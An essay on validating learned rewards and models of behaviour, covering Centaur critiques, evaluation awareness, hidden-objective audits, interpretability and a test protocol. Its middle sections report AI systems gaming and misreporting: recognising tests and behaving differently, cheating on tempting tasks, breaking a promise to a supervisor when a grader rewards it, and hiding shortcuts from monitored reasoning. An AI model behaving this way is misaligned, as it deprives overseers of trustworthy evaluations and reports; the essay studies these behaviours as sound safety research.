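If people use certain information to make choices, a model with the right mechanism should do worse without that information. In 2025, researchers applied this test to Centaur, which predicts human choices in psychology experiments. Centaur is not a reward model, but it raises the same question of whether a good fit to choices shows how people make them. Marcel Binz and colleagues built it by training the language model Llama-3.1-70B on Psych-101, which contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised cognitive models did. It also coped with some changes to the tasks. When Binz's team replaced the spaceship in a treasure hunt with a flying carpet, Centaur transferred its strategy, as people had, according to The New York Times (2025).

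Centaur's input consists of the task instructions and a record of what the participant saw and chose. In one task, people learn which trees grow best in two gardens, and press one key to plant a tree and another to reject it. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed this input in the four tasks where Centaur had matched people best.

| Input | Better than the cognitive models | Better than Llama without the extra training |
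|---|---|---|
| Instructions removed | 4 of 4 tasks | 2 of 4 tasks |
| Instructions replaced by an order always to answer "J" | 4 of 4 tasks | 2 of 4 tasks |
| Everything removed except the participant's choices | 2 of 4 tasks | |

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But every change made its predictions significantly worse (p = 0.006 in one comparison, p < 0.001 in the others), so it did use some of the missing information.

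The result for choices alone is the most informative. A person's past key presses can help predict the next one, even without any information about the task. Psychologists score predictions of choices by the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower is better, and guessing evenly between two keys gives 0.693. If someone repeats her last choice 80% of the time, a model that uses only this habit scores 0.500. A cognitive model that describes the task well but leaves out the habit could easily do worse. Centaur's lead over the cognitive models is therefore weak evidence that it has captured how people think about the task.

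The order to answer "J" is a less convincing test. The record that followed showed the participant pressing other keys too, so the participant was clearly not obeying the order. Centaur was meant to predict what that participant would do next, and a person who understood both the order and the record might also predict that the participant would go on as before.

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) had already found that Centaur could beat the cognitive models without a description of the task. In other tasks, it did worse than those models when its input left out the earlier choices. Xie and Zhu attribute much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in the sequence of choices.

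The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026). They trained fourteen smaller models on the same collection and tested what information the models used in about 30 experiments. In one condition, they kept the wording of the record but replaced what people had seen, and the outcomes of their choices, with placeholders. This destroyed 75.7% of what the models had learned, so the sequence of choices alone can't account for their performance. The models weren't Centaur itself, though, and the drop probably overstates how much they depended on the content, because their predictions became worse than chance. A model that only lacked information could have guessed evenly, so the unfamiliar placeholders must also have misled them.

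This problem affects every test that removes information. If performance stays the same, the model didn't need the information to perform at that level. If performance drops sharply, the model may have needed the information, or the altered input may have been too unlike anything in its training. Replacing the information with realistic but wrong values helps separate these explanations. In the tree task, a developer could describe a leafy tree as bare and see whether the prediction changes as a person's choice would.

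Oh and Gobet also tested their models on new experiments, and the results resemble the failures of learned rewards. The scores of eight models of different sizes were close together on new participants in familiar experiments (0.509 to 0.537) but further apart on 18 unfamiliar experiments (0.788 to 1.033). On the familiar experiments, all fourteen models beat the best language model that lacked the extra training, but only three did so on the unfamiliar ones. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports a similar limit for Centaur. In a card-sorting task outside its training data, Centaur predicted people less well than a specialised model did. When Centaur performed the task itself, it was less accurate than people and more often stuck to a rule that had stopped working.

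The researchers who built Centaur have made little public response to the criticism. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that they did not answer its questions before publication. In the same article, Ding says the work is not meant to deny Centaur's value. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute notes that the critics tested only four tasks, but he thinks they have shifted the burden of proof to those who say that Centaur captures human cognition. That seems right for the claim about mechanism. The criticism does not undermine the claim that Centaur predicts choices well in familiar experiments, which is enough for some uses.

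A developer can run the same kind of test on a reward model by hiding the user's question. Suppose its accuracy falls from 80% to 75%. Chance is 50%, so 25 of the 30 points above chance didn't require the question, and the model's scores may depend little on whether an answer addresses it. But answers often reveal the question, so the developer should also pair each question with a good answer to a different one. The mismatched answer will score much lower than it did with its own question if the model's scores depend on relevance, and about the same if they depend mainly on style.

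## Systems that recognise tests, and evidence from inside the model

Beech trees grow the same way whether or not an ecologist is measuring them, so a forester who checks a model against one stand can assume that the process is the same in stands nobody has visited. That assumption may not hold for a trained policy. Test questions often differ from real requests, for example in their formatting or in their tidy, implausible stories, and a policy that responds to these differences can behave well in tests and differently elsewhere. This dependence of a system's behaviour on signs of a test is called evaluation awareness.

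A frozen reward model gives the same text the same score whether the request comes from a researcher or a training run. A researcher can even score answers that a policy wrote for real users, so the test need not look like a test. It is much harder to disguise a test of a policy, because a policy's behaviour depends on its whole situation, which a developer can't fully reproduce without putting the policy to real use. Policies also go through training that rewards high scores, so they may learn to treat graded situations differently.

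Reward models aren't entirely free of this problem. One that relies on a benchmark's formatting, as some did with boxed mathematics answers, will perform better on the benchmark than elsewhere. If developers try many reward models and keep the one with the best result, they select for such quirks, even though no individual model responds to being tested. A judge that writes out its reasoning could also flag a comparison as looking artificial. Some tests of a reward consist of training a new policy on it and observing the policy's behaviour, so they have all the difficulties of testing policies.

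### What a behavioural test can establish

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats the problem as one of identifiability. An evaluation regime is a finite testing protocol, such as a benchmark, that can produce only certain conversations. A hypothesis specifies how the policy behaves in every possible conversation, tested or not. The policy has access to a signal Z, such as the wording of its instructions or the available tools. It is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on Z and Z carries some information about whether it is being tested. A hypothesis is verifiable if no other hypothesis assigns the same probabilities to everything the tester could observe.

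The theorem assumes that the tester sees only a finite part of all possible conversations, that a policy's behaviour can depend on Z, and that two hypotheses agree in every tested conversation but disagree in some others. Therefore, no test within that regime can distinguish the two hypotheses.

To prove this, we can write the probability of a test transcript as a product of the probabilities of the tester's messages and the policy's replies. The probabilities of the tester's messages are the same under both hypotheses, and by assumption so are those of the policy's replies. Each transcript therefore has the same probability under both hypotheses, and the likelihood ratio is 1 however often the tester repeats the test.

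The proof is short because the last assumption contains most of the conclusion. It would also work for a policy that ignores Z, where it reduces to the familiar point that we can't separate the length and helpfulness rewards with pairs on which they agree. Evaluation awareness makes matters worse because the policy may answer the same request differently in a test and in real use. Copying a real user's request word for word may then not show how the policy handles it in real use, and asking a wider range of questions doesn't help as long as the policy can tell from Z that it is being tested.

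Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to reach a goal without stepping in lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. One policy avoids the lava everywhere, while another takes the safe path only where there are many guardrails and takes a risky shortcut otherwise.

| Policy | Failures in tests | Failures in real use |
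|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful near guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Running each policy 100,000 times in testing could not distinguish the policies. A handful of runs without guardrails would have been enough, since the second policy must fail in about 97% of those, but the tester would have had to suspect that guardrails were the cue. A policy can fail this way without understanding tests or intending to deceive. A third policy in the example uses guardrails to find its way and gets lost without them. This is ordinary brittleness, and the theorem applies to it too.

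How far behaviour can differ depends on how well the policy can recognise a test. Suppose that half of all cases are tests, and that the best possible guess from everything the policy sees is right with probability q. Let V be the difference between its rates of misbehaviour in real use and in tests. Someone who saw only whether the policy misbehaved, and guessed "real use" when it did and "test" when it didn't, would be right with probability (1 + V)/2. This person can't do better than the best guess from the policy's own information, so

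V ≤ 2q − 1

A policy that could guess correctly 55% of the time whether it is being tested can therefore change its rate of misbehaviour by at most 10 percentage points. At 80%, the limit is 60 points. Santos-Grueiro derives a similar limit, V ≤ √(2I), where I is the information that Z carries about whether a test is under way. More realistic tests are therefore useful even if the policy can still guess better than chance.

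A natural objection to the theorem is that training favours simple policies, and a special rule for tests makes a policy more complicated. In response, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to behave differently when told in its instructions that it is being evaluated. This shows that such policies are easy to create on purpose, but not how often ordinary training produces them.

Santos-Grueiro warns against treating good behaviour in a test as proof of good behaviour everywhere, but doesn't claim that benchmarks are badly designed or that a policy which passes must be deceiving anyone. Tests can still find violations and measure how a policy behaves under the tested conditions. The result depends on its assumptions, and would not hold for policies too simple to respond to context.

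### How often models recognise tests

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, presents the latest findings of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models before their release. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives many of the figures. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. In June, Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reported that test awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

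The 96% figure does not show how well the model can recognise a test without the corresponding rate in real use. If the model also wondered whether it was being tested in 96% of real conversations, its suspicion would not distinguish tests from real use, and behaviour that depended only on that suspicion would be the same in both settings.

A low figure would not be reassuring either, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the think tank IAPS, cites AISI's earlier results for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. If it recognised real use equally well, its rate of misbehaviour could in principle differ by up to 60 percentage points between evaluations and real use.

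Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming a weaker check. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. Recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's summary, conclude that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

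The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The tests involved long tasks in which an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, whereas the fear is that models will do better when tested. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was wrong. The gap between tests and real use was also largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

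In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum author peralice (2026) reports a small experiment that seems to contradict this. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it into cheating, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. These results come from a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative. They may also fit with those of Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line revealed both that the task was a test and what it measured.

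Researchers can use this sensitivity to find out which mechanism a policy has. A policy might do what its developers want because that is its aim, or because the automatic grader in training rewards it. The two mechanisms produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), another Chinese news report, describes how Apollo Research and OpenAI told them apart. They trained two copies of a model on different invented documents to give them opposite beliefs about the developers and the grader. Each copy then promised a supervisor not to edit a certain file, although it could finish its task only by editing it. The last row of the table is for a late version of OpenAI's o3.

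| | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| What the company's leaders supposedly value | Honesty | Finishing the task |
| What the grader supposedly rewards | Finishing the task, even by lying | Honesty |
| How often the model broke its promise | 87% | 9% |

A policy that followed the leaders' wishes should have kept its promise in the first copy and broken it in the second. This one did the reverse, which is strong evidence that its choice depended on what it believed the grader would reward. The researchers instilled the beliefs through training because a statement in the prompt might have looked like part of a test. The result is limited to situations like this one, and the developers could design the experiment only after considering that the policy might be following the grader instead of the leaders.

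### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

If two mechanisms produce the same behaviour in every available test, researchers can only tell them apart by looking for the mechanism itself. For a neural network, structural realism would mean that its internal computations correspond to the steps of the supposed mechanism. Researchers have a big advantage over ecologists because they can record every number inside a network and change any of them, but they don't know in advance what the numbers represent.

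Santos-Grueiro argues for this kind of evidence by adding the policy's internal states to the transcript. Two hypotheses that give identical replies can then be distinguished if their internal states differ in some tested conversation. But any two networks will differ in many ways, so the auditor also has to know which internal state goes with which hypothesis. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that current tools can establish this reliably.

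Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as a tendency to give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited other flaws from the documents, which its training had never rewarded. This is a good example of a secondary prediction, because we would expect it from a model with the general objective of pleasing reward models but not from one that had only learned a list of habits.

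Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model.

| Teams | Access | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The model's weights and its training data | Yes |
| One | Conversations with the model only | No |

The successful teams searched the training data, examined the model's internal features and used prompts designed to elicit what it had learned. Their success shows that an audit can find an objective that the model doesn't disclose. It is weaker evidence that inspecting the model's internals helps, because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, and we can't tell which it needed more. The training data included documents that described the flaws in plain English, so anyone who searched for the right words could find them. An objective that arose by accident would leave no such documents, so its auditors might have to rely much more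 on the model's internals.

### Inspecting reward models

Reward models are easier to inspect than policies in one respect, because they output a single number and a researcher can ask for as many scores as she likes. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), the source of the "Freedom" and "Love" results, scored every possible one-token answer to questions such as the one about the greatest thing ever. That meant about 128,000 tokens for a model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Gemma, including word fragments, emoji and bits of computer code.

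The Gemma model from that pair gave its lowest scores to slurs and to words about violence, and the Llama model gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The Llama model gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score, just above a programming command. Christian and colleagues suggest that the models learned to penalise such words themselves because they appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data. An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss this, because hardly anyone would answer this question with such a word.

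However, a good reward model might give a low score simply because a plural noun for any group of people is an odd answer to the question. Scoring "heterosexuals" as well would help distinguish a penalty for odd answers from a penalty for a particular group.

Christian and colleagues also found that most of the ten models gave higher scores to more common words. Positive words tend to be common, which could explain the pattern for a question about the greatest thing ever. When they controlled for how positive each word was, the number of models with a significant effect fell from eight to five for that question, but rose from seven to eight for a question about the worst thing ever. Word frequency has no obvious connection with what people value, so the effect may be left over from the base model's original training to predict likely words.

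These results come from a complete search of a tiny fraction of the possible answers. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion two-token answers, and real answers contain hundreds of tokens. Some of the scores may also have no practical effect, because a policy is unlikely to reply with a stray piece of code.

Scoring every token is still a way of studying outputs. To look inside a network, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the first one's internal state as a sum of a few features from a long list:

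h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here h is the list of numbers at some point inside the network, each d is a fixed pattern of numbers, and each f is the strength of that pattern in the current text. Most strengths are zero for any given text. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts in which it is strongest.

This is especially convenient for a reward model whose last step is a weighted sum of its final internal state. If w is the list of weights, a feature contributes f × (w·d) to the score. Suppose one feature responds to apologies, its strength f in an answer is 2, and w·d is 0.75. The apology then adds 1.5 points. If two answers would otherwise score equally, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the one with the apology an 82% chance of being preferred.

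Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann applied sparse autoencoders to a reward model in *Interpreting Preference Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They found features with a large causal effect on the score and used these findings to write text that raised it. But the features they identified did not account for all of the difference in score between answers.

Such a feature is better evidence than a judge's stated reasons because researchers can change it and observe the effect. Its label, however, is only an interpretation. If length and helpfulness always go together in the collected texts, the autoencoder may combine them into one feature, and the researchers would need to test it on padded answers to find out which one it responds to.

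### Many explanations of one network

Internal explanations can be equifinal too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the standard methods for explaining a network's computations lead to a unique explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, a logical operation that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. Two of them are

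(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The formulas give the same output for all four possible inputs, so testing outputs cannot show which one a network uses. Evidence from inside the network ought to settle the question, and this network was small enough to search exhaustively.

One common method starts by finding a circuit, a part of the network that can do the task on its own. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They could interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps in about 536 ways on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total. Another method starts with a formula and looks for neurons that act as its intermediate steps. To check a match, researchers change those neurons' values and see whether the output changes as the formula predicts. Two candidate formulas passed this check perfectly, in a total of 159 places.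 Interventions inside a network therefore don't guarantee a unique explanation, even when they all have the predicted effect.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the first method rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one explanation. Training a network to compute several logical operations at once reduced the number, up to about four operations. Adding patterns has much the same effect in ecology.

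Some of the 85 circuits may differ only slightly, since a circuit with a superfluous neuron counts separately from the same circuit without it. Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments. They also question whether an entirely different explanation should be rejected merely because it involves one more neuron.

They discuss several other replies. Researchers could require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, and to show that the parts it leaves out have no effect. They could also require an explanation to pass several kinds of test, as neuroscientists do. Or they could accept several explanations as valid if all of them help to predict and control the network. Physicists already accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make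 identical predictions.

Large language models might also differ from toy networks. They use the same neurons for a huge number of tasks, and the experiment with several operations suggests that this could reduce the ambiguity. But Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models must show why. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

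The reply based on use is the most helpful for validating a reward. As with rival rewards, ambiguity does no harm if all the explanations lead to the same answer to the question being asked. Any correct explanation of the XOR network must use both inputs, because the output can't be computed from only one. An auditor who needs to know whether B matters can therefore be confident that it does, even though she can't say which logical steps the network performs. Similarly, a developer who asks whether a reward model depends on length needs much less than a full account of how the model works.

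She can also test an internal explanation by checking what else it predicts. Suppose she finds a feature that seems to represent length, and calculates that it adds 1.5 points to an answer's score when she pads the answer to twice its length. If she is right, padding new answers to twice their length should raise their scores by about that much, and suppressing the feature should remove most of the increase. If the scores rise but suppressing the feature makes no difference, the reward model depends on length through some other part of the network.

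## A procedure for validating a learned reward

A developer who runs tests one at a time after training can stop once her reward model has passed a few. If she does, she has chosen her evidence partly by its results. Agent-based modellers had a related problem, because they used many kinds of test and seldom explained which test suited which question. To address this, Troost, Huber and colleagues (2022) proposed a twelve-step protocol in *How to keep it adequate*. They treat validation as supporting every premise behind a conclusion, from the wording of the question to the remaining uncertainty, rather than as a single check after calibration.

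The eight steps in the table combine their protocol with pattern-oriented modelling. The middle column describes established methods in simulation, although many modellers skip some of them. The last column is a proposal. Researchers have tried parts of it on rewards, but none of the studies described so far tests the whole procedure.

| Step | In simulation | Proposed for a learned reward |
|---|---|---|
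| 1. State the use | Define the question and the situations the answer must cover | Say whether the reward will rank drafts, train a policy or show what people want |
| 2. Write down rivals | List the plausible models, including a very simple one | List rival rewards, each with a planner, and include a length rule |
| 3. Choose patterns | Pick observations of different kinds that bear on the question | Before training, pick kinds of comparison on which the rivals disagree |
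| 4. Reserve some | Keep some data out of calibration | Keep whole kinds of comparison away from anyone who trains or selects the reward |
| 5. Set tolerances | Decide how close a match must be | Set a minimum score for each kind of comparison |
| 6. Reject rivals | Drop models that miss a pattern | Drop rewards that fall below any minimum |
| 7. Test secondary predictions | Check outputs that nobody fitted | Predict the effect of an edit, a new situation or policy training, then check |
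| 8. Report what survives | Describe the remaining models and their uncertainty | Report every score, the surviving rivals and the rivals nobody tested |

### Stating the use and listing the rivals

How far a developer can rely on a reward model's measured accuracy depends on how she will use the model. According to Troost and colleagues, a modeller can expect similar accuracy in use if the observations represent the situations she cares about, even if the model is a black box. A reward model that ranks drafts by the same assistant for the same users as in the test data is close to this case. If the situations differ, the observations can still help her choose between rival models, but her predictions then depend on the chosen model having the right mechanism. Policy training changes the situations, so a developer can use held-out comparisons to reject rival reward models, but she can't assume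 that a model with 90% accuracy on those comparisons will be right 90% of the time during training.

Which errors matter also depends on how the model will be used. Troost and colleagues describe a hypothetical simulation in which farmers foresee the effects of climate change perfectly and always help neighbours in trouble. Real farmers do neither, so the model overstates their incomes. If even the simulated farmers go hungry, real ones will probably need government help, and the model's bias strengthens this conclusion. But if the simulated farmers do well, we can't conclude that real ones will too. A developer can use a reward model known to favour long answers in the same way. She can trust it more than usual when it scores the shorter answer higher, and ask a person to check when it scores the longer one higher.

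Once the developer has a list of rivals, she can work out on paper whether her planned comparisons would tell them apart. Troost and colleagues call this checking structural identifiability. If the comparisons wouldn't tell them apart, she has to cover a wider range of situations or measure something else.

Each rival reward needs a planner, a model of how raters' values lead to their votes, because different values can lead to the same votes. Raters who value correctness but trust a long answer when they can't check it will often vote like raters who enjoy long answers. Giving both groups a reference solution should change the first group's votes much more than the second's.

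The tests also need checking. Gallagher and colleagues suggest giving a model an assumption that is demonstrably wrong. If the altered model reproduces the important patterns less well, modellers can have more confidence in the original. The developer of a learned reward could relabel the training comparisons so that the longer answer always wins, and train a second reward model on them. If this second model passes the same tests, the tests are too weak.

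### An invented example with three rewards

In an invented example, a developer has three reward models for an assistant that answers factual questions. One tracks correctness, one length and one agreement with the user's opinion, but she doesn't know which is which. In 950 of her 1,000 held-out pairs, the answer people chose was correct, longer and more in line with the user's opinion than the alternative. In the other 50, people chose the correct answer, which was shorter and agreed less with the user.

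The three models score 100%, 95% and 95%. Real raters make mistakes, which would lower all three scores and make the gap look like a small difference in quality.

The developer then builds 200 pairs in which the correct answer is shorter and contradicts the user. In one pair, the user believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The correct answer is a one-sentence correction, while the wrong one is a long agreement. The scores are now 100%, 0% and 0%. She could have found the same result by scoring the 50 unusual pairs separately instead of averaging them with the other 950.

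She still can't tell the length reward from the agreement reward, because they have ranked the answers the same way in all 1,200 pairs. She needs to tell them apart to repair them, since the length reward needs training pairs with padded answers and the agreement reward needs pairs with mistaken users. She therefore builds another 200 pairs. The correct answer is longer but contradicts the user in half of them, and is shorter but agrees with the user in the other half.

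| Pairs | Correctness | Length | Agreement | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 held-out pairs | 100% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 200 pairs, correct answer is shorter and contradicts the user | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 pairs, correct answer is longer and contradicts the user | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 100 pairs, correct answer is shorter and agrees with the user | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| All 1,400 pairs | 100% | 75% | 75% | 82% |

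The last column shows a rival she hadn't listed, a mixture that gives an answer 2 points for being correct, 1.5 for being the longer of the two and 1 for agreeing with the user. A correct answer that is shorter and disagrees with the user gets 2 points, while an incorrect answer that is longer and agrees gets 2.5. In every other kind of pair, the correct answer scores higher. On the first two sets, the mixture looks the same as a reward that ignores correctness, although it gives correctness the most weight. Real reward models are probably more like the mixture than like any of the pure rewards.

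With real raters, the developer has to set tolerances before she sees the scores. Suppose she requires at least 85 correct verdicts in each set of 100 pairs. A reward model that is right 90% of the time on such pairs will fail a given set by chance about 4% of the time, and at least one of the two sets about 8% of the time. A model that is right 75% of the time will pass a given set about 1% of the time. If she wants fewer good models to fail, she can lower the minimum or build more pairs.

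The correctness reward passes every test, but a reward the developer never considered might pass them too. If the people who wrote the correct answers looked up the facts and cited their sources, while the wrong answers had no citations, a reward for citations would also score 100% on the 400 built pairs. The developer can test for this with a secondary prediction. If the surviving reward tracks correctness, changing one date in a correct answer to a wrong date should lower the answer's score, even though the length, tone and citations stay the same. The citation reward would give both versions the same score.

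### What current benchmarks cover

*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. Outside the ties domain, a reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. An overall average hides differences between domains. The best model in the paper's 2025 results averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u.

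Questions in the ties domain, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several equally good answers. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. A model that strongly preferred red to green could rank both above a wrong answer and still lose marks. This test is useful for anyone who plans to train a policy on the reward model, because the policy would learn such a preference.

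The benchmark's domains cover different subjects, but they weren't designed to make a particular pair of rival rewards disagree. The benchmark also can't show whether a reward suits a given policy. *RewardBench 2* reports that policy training can go much worse when the reward model and the policy come from different language model families.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is the closest published counterpart to the invented example. For each question, it includes a right answer and a wrong answer, each in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each right version with each wrong one gives nine pairs. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the easy pairs, the styles match in the normal pairs, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the hard pairs. A reward that always ranked the more elaborate style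 higher would score 100% on the easy pairs, 0% on the hard pairs and, if it ranked answers with matching styles at random, 50% overall.

In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence that said Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a vague clause to the end of the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores imply that about 54% of people would prefer the longer wrong answer to the correct one.

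Skywork-Reward, one of the strongest reward models of 2024, averaged 70.1% on RM-Bench but only 46.6% on the hard pairs. The latter score is worse than guessing but far better than 0%, so both style and content must have influenced the model's scores. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which proposes a method for removing biases from reward models, uses RM-Bench's three levels of difficulty and notes that a reward based on content should score highly on all of them.

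A high score on all three levels would still not rule out some rivals. RM-Bench doesn't systematically vary agreement with the user, and it only partly separates formatting from length. In the safety questions, the plain, detailed right answers average 172 tokens and the formatted wrong ones 438, so a model that prefers the wrong ones may be responding to formatting or to length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) covers some of what is missing by testing reward models on comparisons altered with sycophantic phrasing. But to separate agreement from length, a developer would also need to keep answer length constant.

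These benchmarks help with choosing patterns and rejecting rivals, but whoever validates the reward must still state its intended use and list the rivals that matter for that use. A published benchmark also can't serve as a reserved test for long.

### How training on a test spends its value

Suppose a good reward always passes the 200 built pairs and a bad one passes 5% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the reward is good by 1/0.05 = 20. If the developer adds 2,000 similar pairs to the training data, a bad reward may pass 90% of the time, and a pass would then multiply the odds by only about 1.1.

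Training on such pairs may well improve the reward, but the developer can't use the same kind of pair to check whether it did. The new reward might track correctness, or it might have learned to prefer short answers to brief factual questions like those in the built pairs. To tell which, she needs a kind of comparison that wasn't used in training. This is why, in the fourth step, she reserves whole kinds of comparison and not just a random sample of pairs.

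Choosing between reward models by their scores on a test also makes the test less informative, even if nobody trains on it. If a developer tries 20 bad reward models that each have an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one will pass 64% of the time. *RewardBench 2* protects against one form of this problem. About 70% of its prompts are unpublished questions from real users, and the researchers checked that none of its prompts appeared in twenty widely used tests of language models. If the prompts overlapped, a reward model's benchmark score could seem to predict a policy's results on another test because both contained the same questions. But once a benchmark is public, developers can train on it or use its scores to choose between models.

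Google described a related case in October 2026. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

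If the 26% figure is a good measure of how many shortcuts the model took, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. Anyone judging the model by the words in its reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

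Training on reasons worked better for Lai and colleagues, who rewarded judges only when the verdict was correct and the stated reasons matched the reference reasons. The policy trained with the smaller of two judges averaged 59.7 on their tests, compared with 57.6 when the judge had been rewarded for verdicts alone. With the larger judge, the gain was 2.3 points. On a test of instruction following, however, the policy trained with the smaller judge scored 26.9, down from 32.0 before training, while the policy trained with the verdict-only judge scored 30.3.

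The policies' scores are the best evidence that these judges improved, because training did not reward the judges for those scores. The judges' own fidelity scores also rose, but training rewarded almost exactly what they measure. Lai and colleagues used different graders for training and the final test, which makes the fidelity scores slightly better evidence, although Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference reasons for both.

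The two cases differ in how easily a model could satisfy the training signal without changing its behavior. Google's model could avoid the penalty on its reasoning by not mentioning a shortcut. Lai and colleagues' judges had to name the specific merits of an answer and reach the right verdict, which is harder to fake. Stated reasons may still differ from actual ones, so a developer who trains on reasons should validate the judge by editing answers rather than by its stated reasons.

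### Costs, rivals and disagreement

Good test pairs take a lot of work to make because people have to check them. For the chat section of RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues started with 519 questions and inserted factual errors into the answers. They kept a question only if human annotators confirmed that the right answer was right and that the wrong one contained the intended error, which left fewer than 200 questions. Reference reasons take even more work. Lai and colleagues note that detailed human critiques are scarce, and they used an AI model to write most of theirs.

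A developer can save time by running the fastest tests first. Scoring a few hundred edited answers takes minutes once they exist, so she can reject most bad rewards that way and train new policies only on the rest. The amount of testing should also depend on the intended use. A reward model that picks the best of four drafts for a person to review needs less testing than one that will be used to train a policy for millions of users, because the reviewer can catch its mistakes and the model writing the drafts doesn't learn to exploit its flaws.

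The choice of rivals is harder to improve with money, because the people who trained a reward model may be slow to imagine how it could be wrong. It would help to have someone else list the rivals, and to add any that turn up through strong optimisation or inspecting the model's internal features. Troost and colleagues ask modellers to record the plausible alternatives they did not test, so that readers can judge how much a conclusion depends on leaving them out. In the invented example, that record would have included the citation reward until the developer tested it.

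The example also assumed that people agree on the better answer. If 70% of people prefer a brief answer and 30% prefer a detailed one, no single ranking can match more than 70% of their votes, so a minimum score of 85% would reject every reward. The developer should therefore measure how often people agree before setting the tolerances. With a 70/30 split, two randomly chosen people agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

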